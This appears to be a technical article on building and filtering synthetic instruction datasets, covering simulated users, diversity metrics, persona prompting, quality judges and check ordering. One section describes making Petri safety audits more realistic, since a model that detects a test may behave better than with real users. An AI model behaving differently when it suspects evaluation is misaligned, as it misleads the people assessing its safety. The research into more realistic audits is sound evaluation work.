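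A simulated user can match real users on one dimension but not on others. With the general persona, GPT-5.2 had almost the same error rate as real users (9.91 against 9.17) but wrote more than four times as many words. UserLM-8b came closest to real users on most dimensions, but it had two advantages. It was trained on WildChat, which supplied some of the test conversations, and Liu and colleagues regenerated any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, as UserLM-8b's creators advised.

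Because the simulated users attempt the same tasks as the real ones, realsim can't show whether a dataset has the wrong tasks. To check SynthQuestions, a developer would also need to compare its mix of subjects and intents with that of a chat log. The choice of log matters because the logs differ so much.

### More realistic messages in a safety test

An unrealistic request in a safety test can let the model detect that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than it would with a real user, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

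The Anthropic fellows tested whether better-written messages would help Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. In a Petri audit, one model plays the user over many turns to draw out bad behaviour from another. The fellows connected this auditor to their prompted Llama 405B generator. The auditor described a message, received several versions, and sent one.

The experiment used five scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with ten audits of up to 30 turns for each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor and Claude Sonnet 4 was the model under test. For comparison, the experiment included the standard version of Petri, a version with a realism filter, and a version in which the auditor could consult a file of WildChat messages.

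To measure realism, Sonnet 4.5 was repeatedly shown an audit next to a real conversation and asked to pick out the test. The real conversations were 25 from WildChat in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation, so that the model couldn't identify the test from its subject matter alone.

When the judge saw only the first messages, the audit passed as the real conversation 23% of the time without the generator and 47% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the judge saw whole conversations, the generator did not help.

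The judge's written reasoning suggests why. With the generator, it mentioned unrealistic user behaviour less often, but it still pointed to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations escalated. It was suspicious of harmful situations in general, and often cited them when it mistook a real conversation for a test. It rarely mentioned escalation or odd user behaviour in those cases, so these are probably better signs of a test.

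The fellows decided that the generator wasn't worth adding to Petri. They recommend working on the scenarios and on the course of the conversation, for example by basing audits on data from real use. Natural wording also won't help a dataset of single requests if the page and the motivation give nobody a reason to write.

Human reviewers may also miss signs of an artificial prompt that a model detects. Chalkidis had three language models rank the same kinds of prompt that people had ranked. People ranked templated prompts first 14.5 percentage points less often than the most favoured kind, and the models did so 29.5 points less often. Chalkidis did not test whether a model responds differently to a prompt it detects as artificial.

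Artificial wording can distort a result even if the model never identifies the prompt as a test. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-5.4 mini's answers to neutral political prompts averaged 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts came from templates and 0.07 when they were generated. Chalkidis attributes this mainly to loaded phrases in the templates, such as "the Russian invasion" in a question meant to be neutral.

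### When realism is worth the trouble

Realism matters most when the aim is to predict how a system will perform with real users. In one of Zerhoudi and colleagues' test sets, real searchers' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the wordy simulated searcher found something relevant 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned one 14%. A developer who relied on the wordy version would have missed most of the failures. On an easier set, where real searchers did better, neither version was clearly biased.

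A harder test isn't always more accurate, though. GPT-4o's average score on maths and programming tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when Naous and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with UserLM-8b as the simulated user. They consider the lower score more realistic. But UserLM-8b also gave less of the necessary information and often added demands that weren't part of the task, so it may have caused some of the failures.

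The evidence on training is indirect. Zhu and colleagues got gains from carefully selected requests, and Suh and colleagues from lifelike simulated users, but neither result settles whether a hard, artificial request trains a model better than a realistic one with an equally good answer.

Real text is also not always the best training material. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on their simulated conversations and, separately, on the same amount of data in which an agent responded to recorded messages from real users. On their own benchmark of multi-turn tasks, the model scored 76.2% before training, 80.3% after training on the simulated conversations and 75.6% after training on the recorded messages. A recorded user can't react to what the new agent does, so the next message may make no sense, a problem that single requests don't have.

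It is reasonable to match the requests to the skill being trained. Artificial requests suit skills such as maths or obeying many constraints at once, where the requests need to be hard and a program can often check the answer. An assistant that has to work out what people mean, or decide when to ask a question, needs practice with requests as people write them. In either case, the final test set should contain real requests, because a model may do well on synthetic ones only by having learned patterns in the generator's output.

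## What personas add to variety

Developers often add personas to make requests more varied, expecting different people to ask for different things. Published results seem to contradict each other, mostly because some studies measure variety in wording, some in subject matter and some in the people who seem to be asking.

### Measuring sameness

The simplest measures look only at words. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, recommend the compression ratio. They join all the texts into one file and compress it with gzip, a program that replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies:

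$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{size of the file}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

A 1,000-kilobyte file that compresses to 400 kilobytes has a compression ratio of 2.5, and a more repetitive one that compresses to 250 has a ratio of 4. Calculating the ratio on parts of speech instead of words helps detect repeated sentence patterns. For example, "How can I design a garden?" and "How can I write a speech?" are about different topics but have the same sequence of parts of speech.

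Other measures count repeated word sequences. The requests "How can I fix my bike" and "How can I fix my boiler" each contain three four-word sequences, two of which appear in both. N-gram diversity divides the number of different sequences by the total, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. The full score adds the ratios for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so it can't exceed 4. Self-repetition counts how many other texts contain each of a text's four-word sequences, sums those counts, adds one and takes the logarithm. Both requests score log(2 + 1), or 1.10.

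Most of these scores depend on length, because a longer text has more chances to repeat something. When Shaib and colleagues controlled for length, the compression ratio of Open Assistant, a human-written set, fell from 2.89 to 2.37, while the ratio of Unnatural Instructions, a synthetic set, rose from 4.19 to 6.04.

Counting words also misses paraphrases. "My boiler won't start" and "The heating is dead" have no words in common, but an embedding model should place them close together. The usual embedding measure is the average distance between all pairs of texts, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity. This average barely changes once a set is fairly varied. Suppose a large set divides evenly into groups of identical requests, with a cosine similarity of zero between groups. The average distance is 0.99 for 100 groups and 0.995 for 200, although the second set has twice as many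 kinds of request.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a measure that would double. They put the similarity of every pair of the $n$ texts into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. These add up to one and behave like the shares of separate kinds of text. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

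The score is an effective number of distinct items. It is 2 for two unrelated requests, 1 for two identical ones, and 1.75 for two with a similarity of 0.5, which have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25. The score also falls when one kind of request dominates. A set of ninety identical requests for a cover letter and ten identical requests about a heat pump has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and scores only 1.38.

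Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how unrelated the topics were. The Vendi Score's ranking of the sets had an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. Graph entropy, which measures a network built from the embeddings, reached 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against average pairwise distance, although it did better with some embedding models than with others.

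### Persona prompts against human ones

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tests the claim about personas most directly. It compares two sets of human-written prompts, Dolly and No Robots, with two sets that models wrote from Persona Hub's personas, one from Persona Hub itself and the other from Tülu 3, an open project for fine-tuning language models. Lower scores mean more variety in every column except n-gram diversity.

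| Prompts | Compression ratio | Part-of-speech ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | BERTScore similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (human) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (human) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both synthetic sets did worse than both human sets on every measure. The last column, BERTScore, adds little, because Shaib and colleagues found that this measure, which compares texts through embeddings, hardly distinguishes human-written from model-written text.

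The gaps may be partly due to differences in prompt length and set size. Kambhatla and colleagues report neither, and self-repetition tends to rise as a set grows because each text has more others to match. The comparison is good evidence that personas don't make a model's requests as varied in wording as people's. But it includes no synthetic prompts written without personas, so it can't show whether the requests would have been even more alike without them.

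### A hundred prompts and a hundred personas

Kambhatla and colleagues' other experiment does include a condition without personas, but it gives the personas to the models answering the prompts. They took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and 100 detailed personas from Persona Hub, and had models answer every prompt as every persona, which makes 10,000 answers. They repeated this with coarse personas, made by cutting each description to its first clause, so that "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". In some runs, they also limited each answer to roughly the length of the human one.

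They then scored sets of 100 answers, one to each prompt and each from a different persona. For most measures, they averaged the scores over 100 random pairings of personas with prompts. These are the results with the length limit.

| Model | Compression ratio: no persona | Coarse | Detailed | Self-repetition: no persona | Coarse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.56 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
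| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The human answers scored 2.51 and 0.55. Personas lowered the compression ratio by a similar small amount in all four models, including the smallest. They also increased self-repetition in all three Llama models, perhaps because playing a role brings in stock phrases such as "I've had the pleasure of". DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, was the only model whose compression ratio fell without a rise in self-repetition. The figures therefore fit a narrower conclusion than that of Kambhatla and colleagues, who say that personas increase variety, but only in larger models.

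The finding about persona detail is firmer. Detailed personas did no better than coarse ones in any of the Llama models, and only slightly better in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's answers for the two kinds of persona had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts, apparently because a detailed request leaves a persona less room to change the answer.

Adding a persona can change a model's answer very little. In one published example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked for day trips near San Francisco and recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away. It recommended Palm Springs again when given the persona of a PR manager, and again as a PR manager for influencers, this time adding a remark about photographs.

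Each scored batch contained answers to 100 different prompts, so the prompts themselves supplied much of the variety. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much 100 personas would vary the answers to a single prompt. It also provides little evidence about personas who ask the questions, as in SynthQuestions.

### Broad subjects in SynthQuestions

Zhu and colleagues report much better results for their own dataset, SynthQuestions. They embedded 10,000 instructions from each of several synthetic datasets, and SynthQuestions had the highest Vendi Score. It also covered the largest area on a t-SNE plot, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions. The plot is weaker evidence because t-SNE distorts distances and areas on the plot mean little.

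They also measured vocabulary diversity with MTLD, which is roughly the average number of words it takes for repetition to lower a text's share of different words below a set level.

| Dataset | Source | MTLD |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Human | 86.58 |
| SynthQuestions | Synthetic | 77.19 |
| Dolly | Human | 76.62 |
| UltraChat | Synthetic | 73.90 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Human | 59.94 |
| MAmmoTH2 | Synthetic | 53.00 |

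Measured by MTLD, SynthQuestions has a richer vocabulary than the other synthetic sets and several human ones. But MTLD measures how soon words recur in running text, so a million requests could all begin "How can I design" and still score well if each continued with different technical terms.

Neither result isolates the effect of the personas. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the variety of instructions generated from the same documents without a user or a motivation. They also selected the final dataset by topic to make it diverse, which may have raised its Vendi Score.

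### Real users can resemble each other

Human data isn't automatically more varied, either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to list lasting facts about users from their conversations, such as "a developer familiar with Flutter". It then embedded these facts and measured the average distance between users.

| Users | Average distance |
|---|---|
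| CUPID (synthetic) | 0.649 |
| WildChat, uniform sample | 0.656 |
| PrefEval (synthetic) | 0.689 |
| PersonaLens (synthetic) | 0.706 |
| WildChat, filtered and selected for diversity | 0.737 |

A uniform sample of WildChat's users was less varied than two of the three synthetic sets. Zhang and colleagues explain that many WildChat users talked only about coding, and many others used the service too little to reveal much. To get a more varied sample, they removed accounts that looked automated and users with short histories, then repeatedly picked the user farthest from those already chosen.

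The top score is less impressive than it looks, because they selected those users for being far apart in the same kind of embedding they used for the measurement. They didn't select from the synthetic sets this way. The scores are also average pairwise distances, the measure that Su and colleagues advise against. Finally, the scores describe people rather than requests, and two users with similar profiles may ask for quite different things.

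### Subject, person and wording

These results are compatible because a request's subject, sender and wording come from different sources. In SynthQuestions, the documents supply most of the subjects. A page about thyroid nodules and a page about home care will produce requests that are far apart in an embedding, no matter who is asking. This is probably why the dataset has a high Vendi Score.

Personas change the request less, partly because the generator derives them from the document. A medical abstract suggests a medical researcher and an article on children's health suggests a parent, so the persona often repeats information already in the document. Wording depends mainly on the generator, which tends to phrase a parent's request and a researcher's request the same way. Kambhatla and colleagues' measures are sensitive to this similarity in wording.

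*SELF-FOVEATE* (Li, Lu and Zhao, 2025) provides some evidence that personas aren't needed to get more variety from a page. A model lists details in the text, then writes some questions whose answers are single details and others that connect random groups of details. It also turns figures of speech into questions. The table compares this method with Self-QA, which writes questions from the same texts in one step. Higher scores mean more variety, and the wording score is based on overlapping word sequences.

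| Source texts | Wording: Self-QA | Wording: Self-Foveate | Embeddings: Self-QA | Embeddings: Self-Foveate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.838 | 0.851 |
| HotpotQA | 0.463 | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.835 |
| FilmWiki | 0.406 | 0.563 | 0.687 | 0.706 |

The wording changed a lot and the embeddings barely changed, as expected if the documents determine the subjects. However, the scales for wording and embeddings aren't directly comparable, and average embedding distances tend to change little anyway.

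Personas can affect wording when they include instructions about it. Ventirozos and colleagues found that personality traits, which came with hints about wording, widened the range of phrasings for the same car search. A label such as "a family caregiver" has no hints about wording. A developer who wants different phrasing should specify it or use a generator trained on real messages.

### Choosing personas to cover a range

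If a model invents personas one at a time, it tends to return to the same few agreeable people. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, avoid this by deciding where each person should fall before the model describes them:

1. A model reads a short description of a situation and proposes two or three scales on which people in it differ.
2. A program picks positions on those scales, spacing them more evenly than random draws would.
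3. The model turns each position into a brief description of a person, then expands it.

Suppose the situation is a sick lemon tree, and the scales are experience and urgency, each from 0 to 1. The Halton sequence, a common way of spacing points evenly, starts with (0.50, 0.33), (0.25, 0.67), (0.75, 0.11) and (0.13, 0.44). The second point might describe a near-beginner whose tree is dropping leaves fast, and the third an experienced grower in no hurry.

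Paglieri and colleagues then improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. They had 100 of the improved program's personas fill in a personality questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 1,000 real people. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range, and 98% of them stayed within it. Nemotron Personas, a set based on US population statistics, covered 51.5%, and a separate group of real people covered 91.1%.

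Groups of 25 personas also reacted to an imaginary assistant for people moving to London. The generated personas raised 78.9% of the problems that any method found, such as a deposit due before the first salary, while Nemotron's raised 53.5%. A version of the program that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten for diversity reached 73.7%. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require the evolutionary search.

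Language models played all of these personas, and nobody trained an assistant on their requests. Choosing personas to cover a range of people also makes unusual people more common than they are in real life. This is useful when searching for rare failures, but a developer who wants a realistic mix would have to resample the personas.

A developer with a large stock of personas can select a varied subset. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) compares two selection goals. Coverage picks a set in which as many personas as possible from the full stock have a close match, while dispersion picks personas as far from each other as possible, which favours unusual ones. Diversified sets could make models' answers more creative on three benchmarks, but the models used the personas to answer prompts, not to write them.

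### Near-duplicates and repeated openings

Varied personas can still produce nearly the same request, so the finished instructions also need checking for duplicates. The embedding comparison that Zhu and colleagues ran on real requests works on generated ones too. It would catch two requests for a child's exercise plan that differ only in the child's age.

A check based on embedding distance would miss requests that repeat the same opening. "How can I design a diagnostic tool" and "How can I design a lesson plan" are about different things, so their embeddings are far apart. Counting the first four words of each request finds these repeated openings quickly, and a developer can then cap how many requests share an opening or have a model reword the surplus. Deleting them all would be a mistake, since people do begin requests with "How can I".

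Computing time limits the choice of measure for large datasets. Shaib and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair among about 50,000 instructions would take between 48 and 800 hours, depending on the measure. Measuring compression or counting openings is much faster, and a developer can calculate a Vendi Score from embeddings of a sample, as Zhu and colleagues did with 10,000 instructions.

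### Keeping the best of each topic

Selecting instructions by quality can undo the variety supplied by the documents. The judge's seven criteria include technical accuracy, domain knowledge and complexity, so a plain ranking will favour technical subjects. Zhu and colleagues therefore grouped their instructions with BERTopic, a tool that clusters texts by their embeddings and describes each cluster by its characteristic words. They built the final million from the highest-scoring instructions in each topic.

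In this invented example, there is room for three of seven requests.

| Request | Topic | Score | Top three overall | Top one per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a cache for a shop's website | Programming | 7 | Kept | Kept |
| Write tests for a payments app | Programming | 7 | Kept | |
| Plan a move to a new database | Programming | 7 | Kept | |
| Plan a week of care after Dad's hip operation | Family care | 6 | | Kept |
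| Is Mum's cleaner too expensive? | Family care | 4 | | |
| Save a lemon tree that is losing its leaves | Gardening | 5 | | Kept |
| Why are my tomatoes splitting? | Gardening | 3 | | |

Taking the top three requests overall gives an average score of 7 but covers only one topic, while taking the best request from each topic lowers the average to 6 and covers all three. If requests on the same topic were identical and requests on different topics had nothing in common, the second method would raise the Vendi Score from 1 to 3.

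The three programming requests tie, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Ties must have been common in SynthQuestions, because so many unfiltered instructions had full marks. A developer could break ties by choosing the request least like those already kept, which would add variety within each topic.

The result also depends on how finely the tool divides the subjects. If it finds forty programming topics and one gardening topic, equal quotas still produce forty times as much programming. BERTopic normally puts texts that fit no cluster into a leftover group, and discarding that group would lose some of the most unusual requests. Both kinds of selection reject the requests about splitting tomatoes and the cleaner's price, the two that sound most like something a person would type.

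## Scoring for quality and ordering the checks

To pick the best instructions in each topic for SynthQuestions, Zhu and colleagues scored them on seven criteria adapted from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Li, Chiang and colleagues originally used the criteria to find test questions that separate strong models from weak ones. They had a model count how many of the seven each question in a large log met, and built Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 questions, from the questions that scored high.

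### Seven criteria, one point each

The judge answers the questions in the middle column, and the instruction gets a point for every yes. The last column lists Arena-Hard's additional requirements.

| Criterion | SynthQuestions | Stricter in Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does it ask for a specific output? | The output is well defined, with no ambiguity |
| Domain knowledge | Does it cover at least one specific domain? | The answer requires mastery of the domain |
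| Complexity | Does it have several levels of reasoning, components or variables? | Much the same |
| Problem-solving | Does it call for active problem-solving? | Reciting facts or following fixed steps doesn't count |
| Creativity | Does it involve some creativity? | The answer requires new ideas that fit the request |
| Technical accuracy | Does the response have to be technically accurate? | It needs a high degree of precision |
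| Real-world application | Does it relate to real-world applications? | The answer is something a person could act on |

Zhu and colleagues discarded instructions with fewer than three points. They chose three because they consider specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy the most basic requirements, and noticed that instructions without them tend to be unclear. But the rule only counts points, so an instruction that fails all three can still pass by earning points for domain knowledge, creativity and real-world application. They call the threshold a heuristic and deliberately kept it lenient.

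Most of the criteria measure difficulty, which is what a benchmark needs. Li and colleagues found that the higher a question scored, the more reliably GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on it. One of their examples, "Who was the president of the US in 1975", gets only four points, although nothing is wrong with it. The looser wording in SynthQuestions also omits the ban on ambiguity, the one phrase that might have caught requests with missing information.

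### Nearly everything passes

The table compares the unfiltered output of Zhu and colleagues' generator with 75,000 real requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

| Score | Generated instructions | Real requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.0011% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 0.021% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 2.36% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 12.93% | 15.9% |
| 6 | 38.83% | 17.7% |
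| 7 | 44.88% | 0.2% |

Only about 0.8% of the generated instructions fell below the threshold, and nearly all of those scored zero. The share of instructions at each score shrinks steadily from 7 down to 1, then jumps 700-fold at 0. Weak instructions would normally score a point or two, so most of the zeros are probably blank or broken outputs, or replies from the judge that a program couldn't read. Excluding the zeros, the filter removed about 220 instructions per million.

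The high scores partly show that the generator followed its prompt, which contained the same seven criteria and demonstrations that had all received full marks. Zhu and colleagues scored samples from other synthetic datasets in the same way and took their own higher scores as a sign that their method produces complicated instructions efficiently. It may well do so, but the other datasets were presumably generated without these criteria.

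Real requests score much lower. Only about 4% of Zhu and colleagues' cleaned requests got full marks, and only 0.2% of the Chatbot Arena requests did. The gap suggests that a score means little unless we know which model gave it and how the questions were worded. Li and colleagues scored the Chatbot Arena requests using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stricter questions, while Zhu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B and the looser questions on a different mix of requests.

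### Two faulty requests, scored by hand

Two of the published records have faults described earlier. The request about team culture drifts from a newcomer's question to a manager's, and the home-care request leaves out the contents and price of the cleaning package. Zhu and colleagues don't print the scores, but a reader can apply the published questions to both records.

| Criterion | Team culture | Home care |
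|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Yes, a list of steps | Yes, a cost-benefit analysis |
| Domain knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity | Doubtful | Yes |
| Problem-solving | Doubtful | Yes |
| Creativity | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Technical accuracy | No | Doubtful, though the sums have to be right |
| Real-world application | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 3 to 6 | 5 to 7 |

Both pass even if every doubtful answer counts as a no, and the home-care request could get full marks. The invented father's request for things his son could do indoors would lose the point for technical accuracy and perhaps the one for domain knowledge. It could easily rank below the home-care request, although an assistant could answer the father straight away.

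### Asking about the faults directly

None of the seven criteria covers whether an instruction is faithful to its task, complete enough to answer, or likely to come from a real user. Human reviewers have used more suitable questions. For *Kun* (2024), a Chinese project based on backtranslation, 24 annotators checked 3,000 pairs, three to a pair. They marked yes or no for whether each instruction was clear, feasible and relevant to everyday life. A feasibility question might have caught the home-care request.

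Adding up points also lets strengths in some areas make up for a fatal fault in another. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of efficient data-science code, avoids this by having a judge model rate each item from 1 to 3 on four qualities and rejecting any item that gets a 1. From 4,360 posts, 2,301 items remained. The judge also came from a different model family than the generator, to limit self-preference, whereas Zhu and colleagues used Llama 3 models for both.

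Even a very strict judge misses faults. *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching models new knowledge from books, had Llama 3.1 70B rate question-answer pairs out of ten and kept only those with a perfect score. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had found ill-formed. It also removed 26% of all pairs in one set and 32% in the other.

A sensible approach is to keep only requests that get a yes on every essential question, such as whether the request contains what a good answer needs. The seven criteria can then help balance easy and hard requests among those that pass.

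### A model that rates its own training data

In the earlier Humpback project, a different team, Li and colleagues, had the model choose its own training pairs, a method they call self-curation. A model trained only on their human-written pairs rated each backtranslated pair from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the answer was, for example, incomplete, off-topic or promotional, and a 5 meant that it read like the work of an expert assistant. The team then trained a better model on the highest-rated pairs and used it to rate all the backtranslated pairs again.

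In the second round, 195,043 pairs scored at least 4, and the researchers kept the 41,821 that scored at least 4.5. To check the ratings, one of the researchers labelled 250 pairs and judged 20% of them good. Precision and recall are for the good pairs. The last column shows how often LLaMA 7B beat text-davinci-003 after training on 100 selected pairs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
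| First model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 35.7% |
| Second model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 41.0% |

Nearly half of the second model's selections were bad, but 80% of a random selection would have been. The win rates have a margin of error of about three points, so they don't clearly show which of the first two models is better. GPT-4 was far more accurate, and developers who can use a strong judge have little reason to let a weak model rate itself.

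Self-curation also suits backtranslation better than it suits personas and motivations. The rating prompt mainly tests whether a piece of web text sounds like an assistant's answer, and nearly all answers written by a chat model will pass that test.

### Reward scores and difficulty

Another way to judge a request is to see how well models answer it. For *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a reasoning model, the developers generated several responses to each query. They calculated the share of correct responses if they knew the right answer, and otherwise averaged the scores a reward model gave the responses. A low average may mean that the request is either difficult or broken. A broken request could also get a high average, since a reward model might give a high score to a fluent analysis with invented prices.

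*MindLoom* (2026), a method for generating hard reasoning problems, uses three trial solutions per question and keeps the question for fine-tuning only if a judge accepts at least one. This filter removes impossible questions, but also solvable ones that are too hard for the model. It works for maths, but few requests for advice have an answer that a judge can mark as correct.

The Instruction-Following Difficulty score, or IFD, needs no new responses. As *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it compares how well a model predicts the response with and without the instruction. A common version is

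$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

where $L$ is the model's average loss per token. If seeing the instruction halves the loss, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the instruction hardly helps, and developers often select such pairs as difficult ones. But an answer to the wrong question would also score near 1, so the measure can favour pairs that have drifted.

Yang and colleagues tried several selection methods on their 123,786 low-rated examples, mostly choosing 54,888 each time. These are averages over five benchmarks.

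| Selection | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| IFD | 42.2 | 49.8 |
| Response length | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| LESS, which estimates each example's effect on training | 49.7 | 56.8 |

IFD did worse than random selection with both models. Selecting by response length was the best method for Llama but nearly the worst for Mistral, so a developer couldn't have relied on one model's result when training the other. Each figure comes from a single training run. The pool also contained only low-rated examples, and a difficulty measure like IFD may select the worst of them.

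Selecting examples by one measure alone can also make the model worse in ways that measure doesn't capture. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) selected examples whose content the model already knew well, which greatly reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions. The paper fixed this by ranking every example by familiarity and by quality, then averaging the two ranks.

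### Safety classifiers

Zhu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a small model that sorts text into categories of risk, over all of SynthQuestions. It flagged 4.32% of the dataset, or about 43,000 items. Most of these (3.60% of the dataset) fell under specialised advice, a category for subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. No other category reached 0.2%. Intellectual property accounted for 0.158%, defamation for 0.151% and child exploitation for 0.036%, or about 360 items. Zhu and colleagues said they would remove potentially harmful content before releasing the data.

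Deleting every flagged request would remove many of the questions people most need help with, such as what a tax letter means. Zhu and colleagues don't regard items in the advice category as directly harmful, but say users must read the responses with care. A developer can therefore keep these requests and check the answers more strictly. The most serious categories are small enough for a person to read in full. Some harmful requests are worth keeping, with refusals as the responses, to train the assistant to decline. The published figures don't show how many harmful items the classifier missed.

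### Removing benchmark questions

If a test question gets into the training data, the model may score well by remembering it. Zhu and colleagues checked their real examples for overlap with two benchmarks, but they don't describe doing this for the million generated instructions. They also tested their models on GSM8K and MATH, and some of their seed documents came from maths collections, where copies of test problems are most likely to turn up. That is a reason to check the generated instructions too, though it doesn't show that any test problems leaked.

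Searching for long word sequences shared with a benchmark finds exact copies, and comparing embeddings finds many paraphrases. But a generator can change the names and numbers in a test problem enough that neither method detects it. *MindLoom* therefore traces each generated question back to the original it came from, and removes the generated question if the original belongs to one of the paper's benchmarks. The equivalent for a persona-and-motivation dataset is to search the seed documents for benchmark questions before generating anything.

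### Which check goes first

Suppose check A costs $c_A$ per instruction and rejects a share $r_A$ of them, and check B costs $c_B$ and rejects $r_B$. Running A first costs $c_A + (1 - r_A)\,c_B$ per instruction, because B only has to read what A leaves. If the checks reject independently of each other, A should go first when

$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

Suppose a search for benchmark questions uses a thousandth as much compute as a call to a model judge. If the search rejects 0.5% of instructions and the judge rejects 26%, the search uses the compute of 0.2 judge calls per rejected instruction, and the judge uses 3.8. The search should therefore go first, even though it removes very little.

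Certainty matters as well as cost. A blank instruction is definitely faulty, whereas a judge's opinion about drift may be wrong, so it makes sense to remove the clear cases before anyone has to interpret the doubtful ones. A reasonable order is:

1. **Program checks.** Remove blank fields, cut-off text, the wrong language and runs of repeated phrases. Flag references to an absent document.
2. **Duplicates.** Keep one instruction from each group of near-copies.
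3. **Benchmark overlap.**
4. **Safety classifier.**
5. **Judge for missing information**, which sees only the instruction.
6. **Judge for drift**, which also sees the persona and the motivation.
7. **Selection.** Choose the best in each topic, with a realism classifier to help correct the mix.
8. **Hand audit.**

The responses come after all this, so that the developer doesn't pay for answers to faulty requests. They need checks of their own.

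Moving an ordinary check changes the amount of computation but not which instructions pass, because each instruction is checked by itself. Removing duplicates and selecting by topic compare instructions with each other, so moving these steps can change the result. If selection came before the judges, faulty requests with high scores could fill a topic's quota, leaving the topic nearly empty once the judges rejected them. Removing duplicates early saves many judge calls, but the copy that remains may be the faulty one. Storing the other copies until the end solves this.

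Judging is affordable even for large datasets. Li and colleagues estimated that scoring 200,000 requests for Arena-Hard would cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo and $45 with Llama 3 70B. Their estimate covers only the text of the requests, at 250 tokens each. A judge that reads long criteria and explains every answer, as Zhu and colleagues' does, costs several times more.

### A batch of 10,000

The rates in this example are invented. Of the instructions that reach the two judges, 20% lack necessary information and 10% have drifted, and the two faults occur independently. Each judge catches 90% of the instructions with the fault it checks for and wrongly rejects 10% of those without it.

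| Check | Share removed | Instructions left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10,000 |
| Program checks | 2% | 9,800 |
| Duplicates | 15% | 8,330 |
| Benchmark overlap | 0.5% | 8,288 |
| Safety classifier | 0.7% | 8,230 |
| Judge for missing information | 26% | 6,090 |
| Judge for drift | 18% | 4,994 |

Before the judges run, 28% of the 8,230 instructions have at least one of the two faults. Afterwards, 4,994 instructions remain, and about 194 of them (3.9%) still have a fault. The judges also reject 1,126 of the 5,926 sound instructions, or 19%. Together they make 14,320 calls, compared with 17,400 if they had run before the cheaper checks.

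If the scores of the original 10,000 followed the published distribution, the SynthQuestions threshold would have removed about 79 of them, all but two with a score of zero.

### Reading 300 instructions by hand

A person can't read the whole dataset but can read a random sample. If a share $p$ of the instructions is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in $n$ random ones is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

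$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

If a reviewer reads 300 random instructions and finds no faults, the fault rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a minute per instruction, the review takes five hours. In a dataset of a million, a rate just under 1% still means nearly 10,000 faulty instructions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require reading 3,000 instructions without finding a fault.

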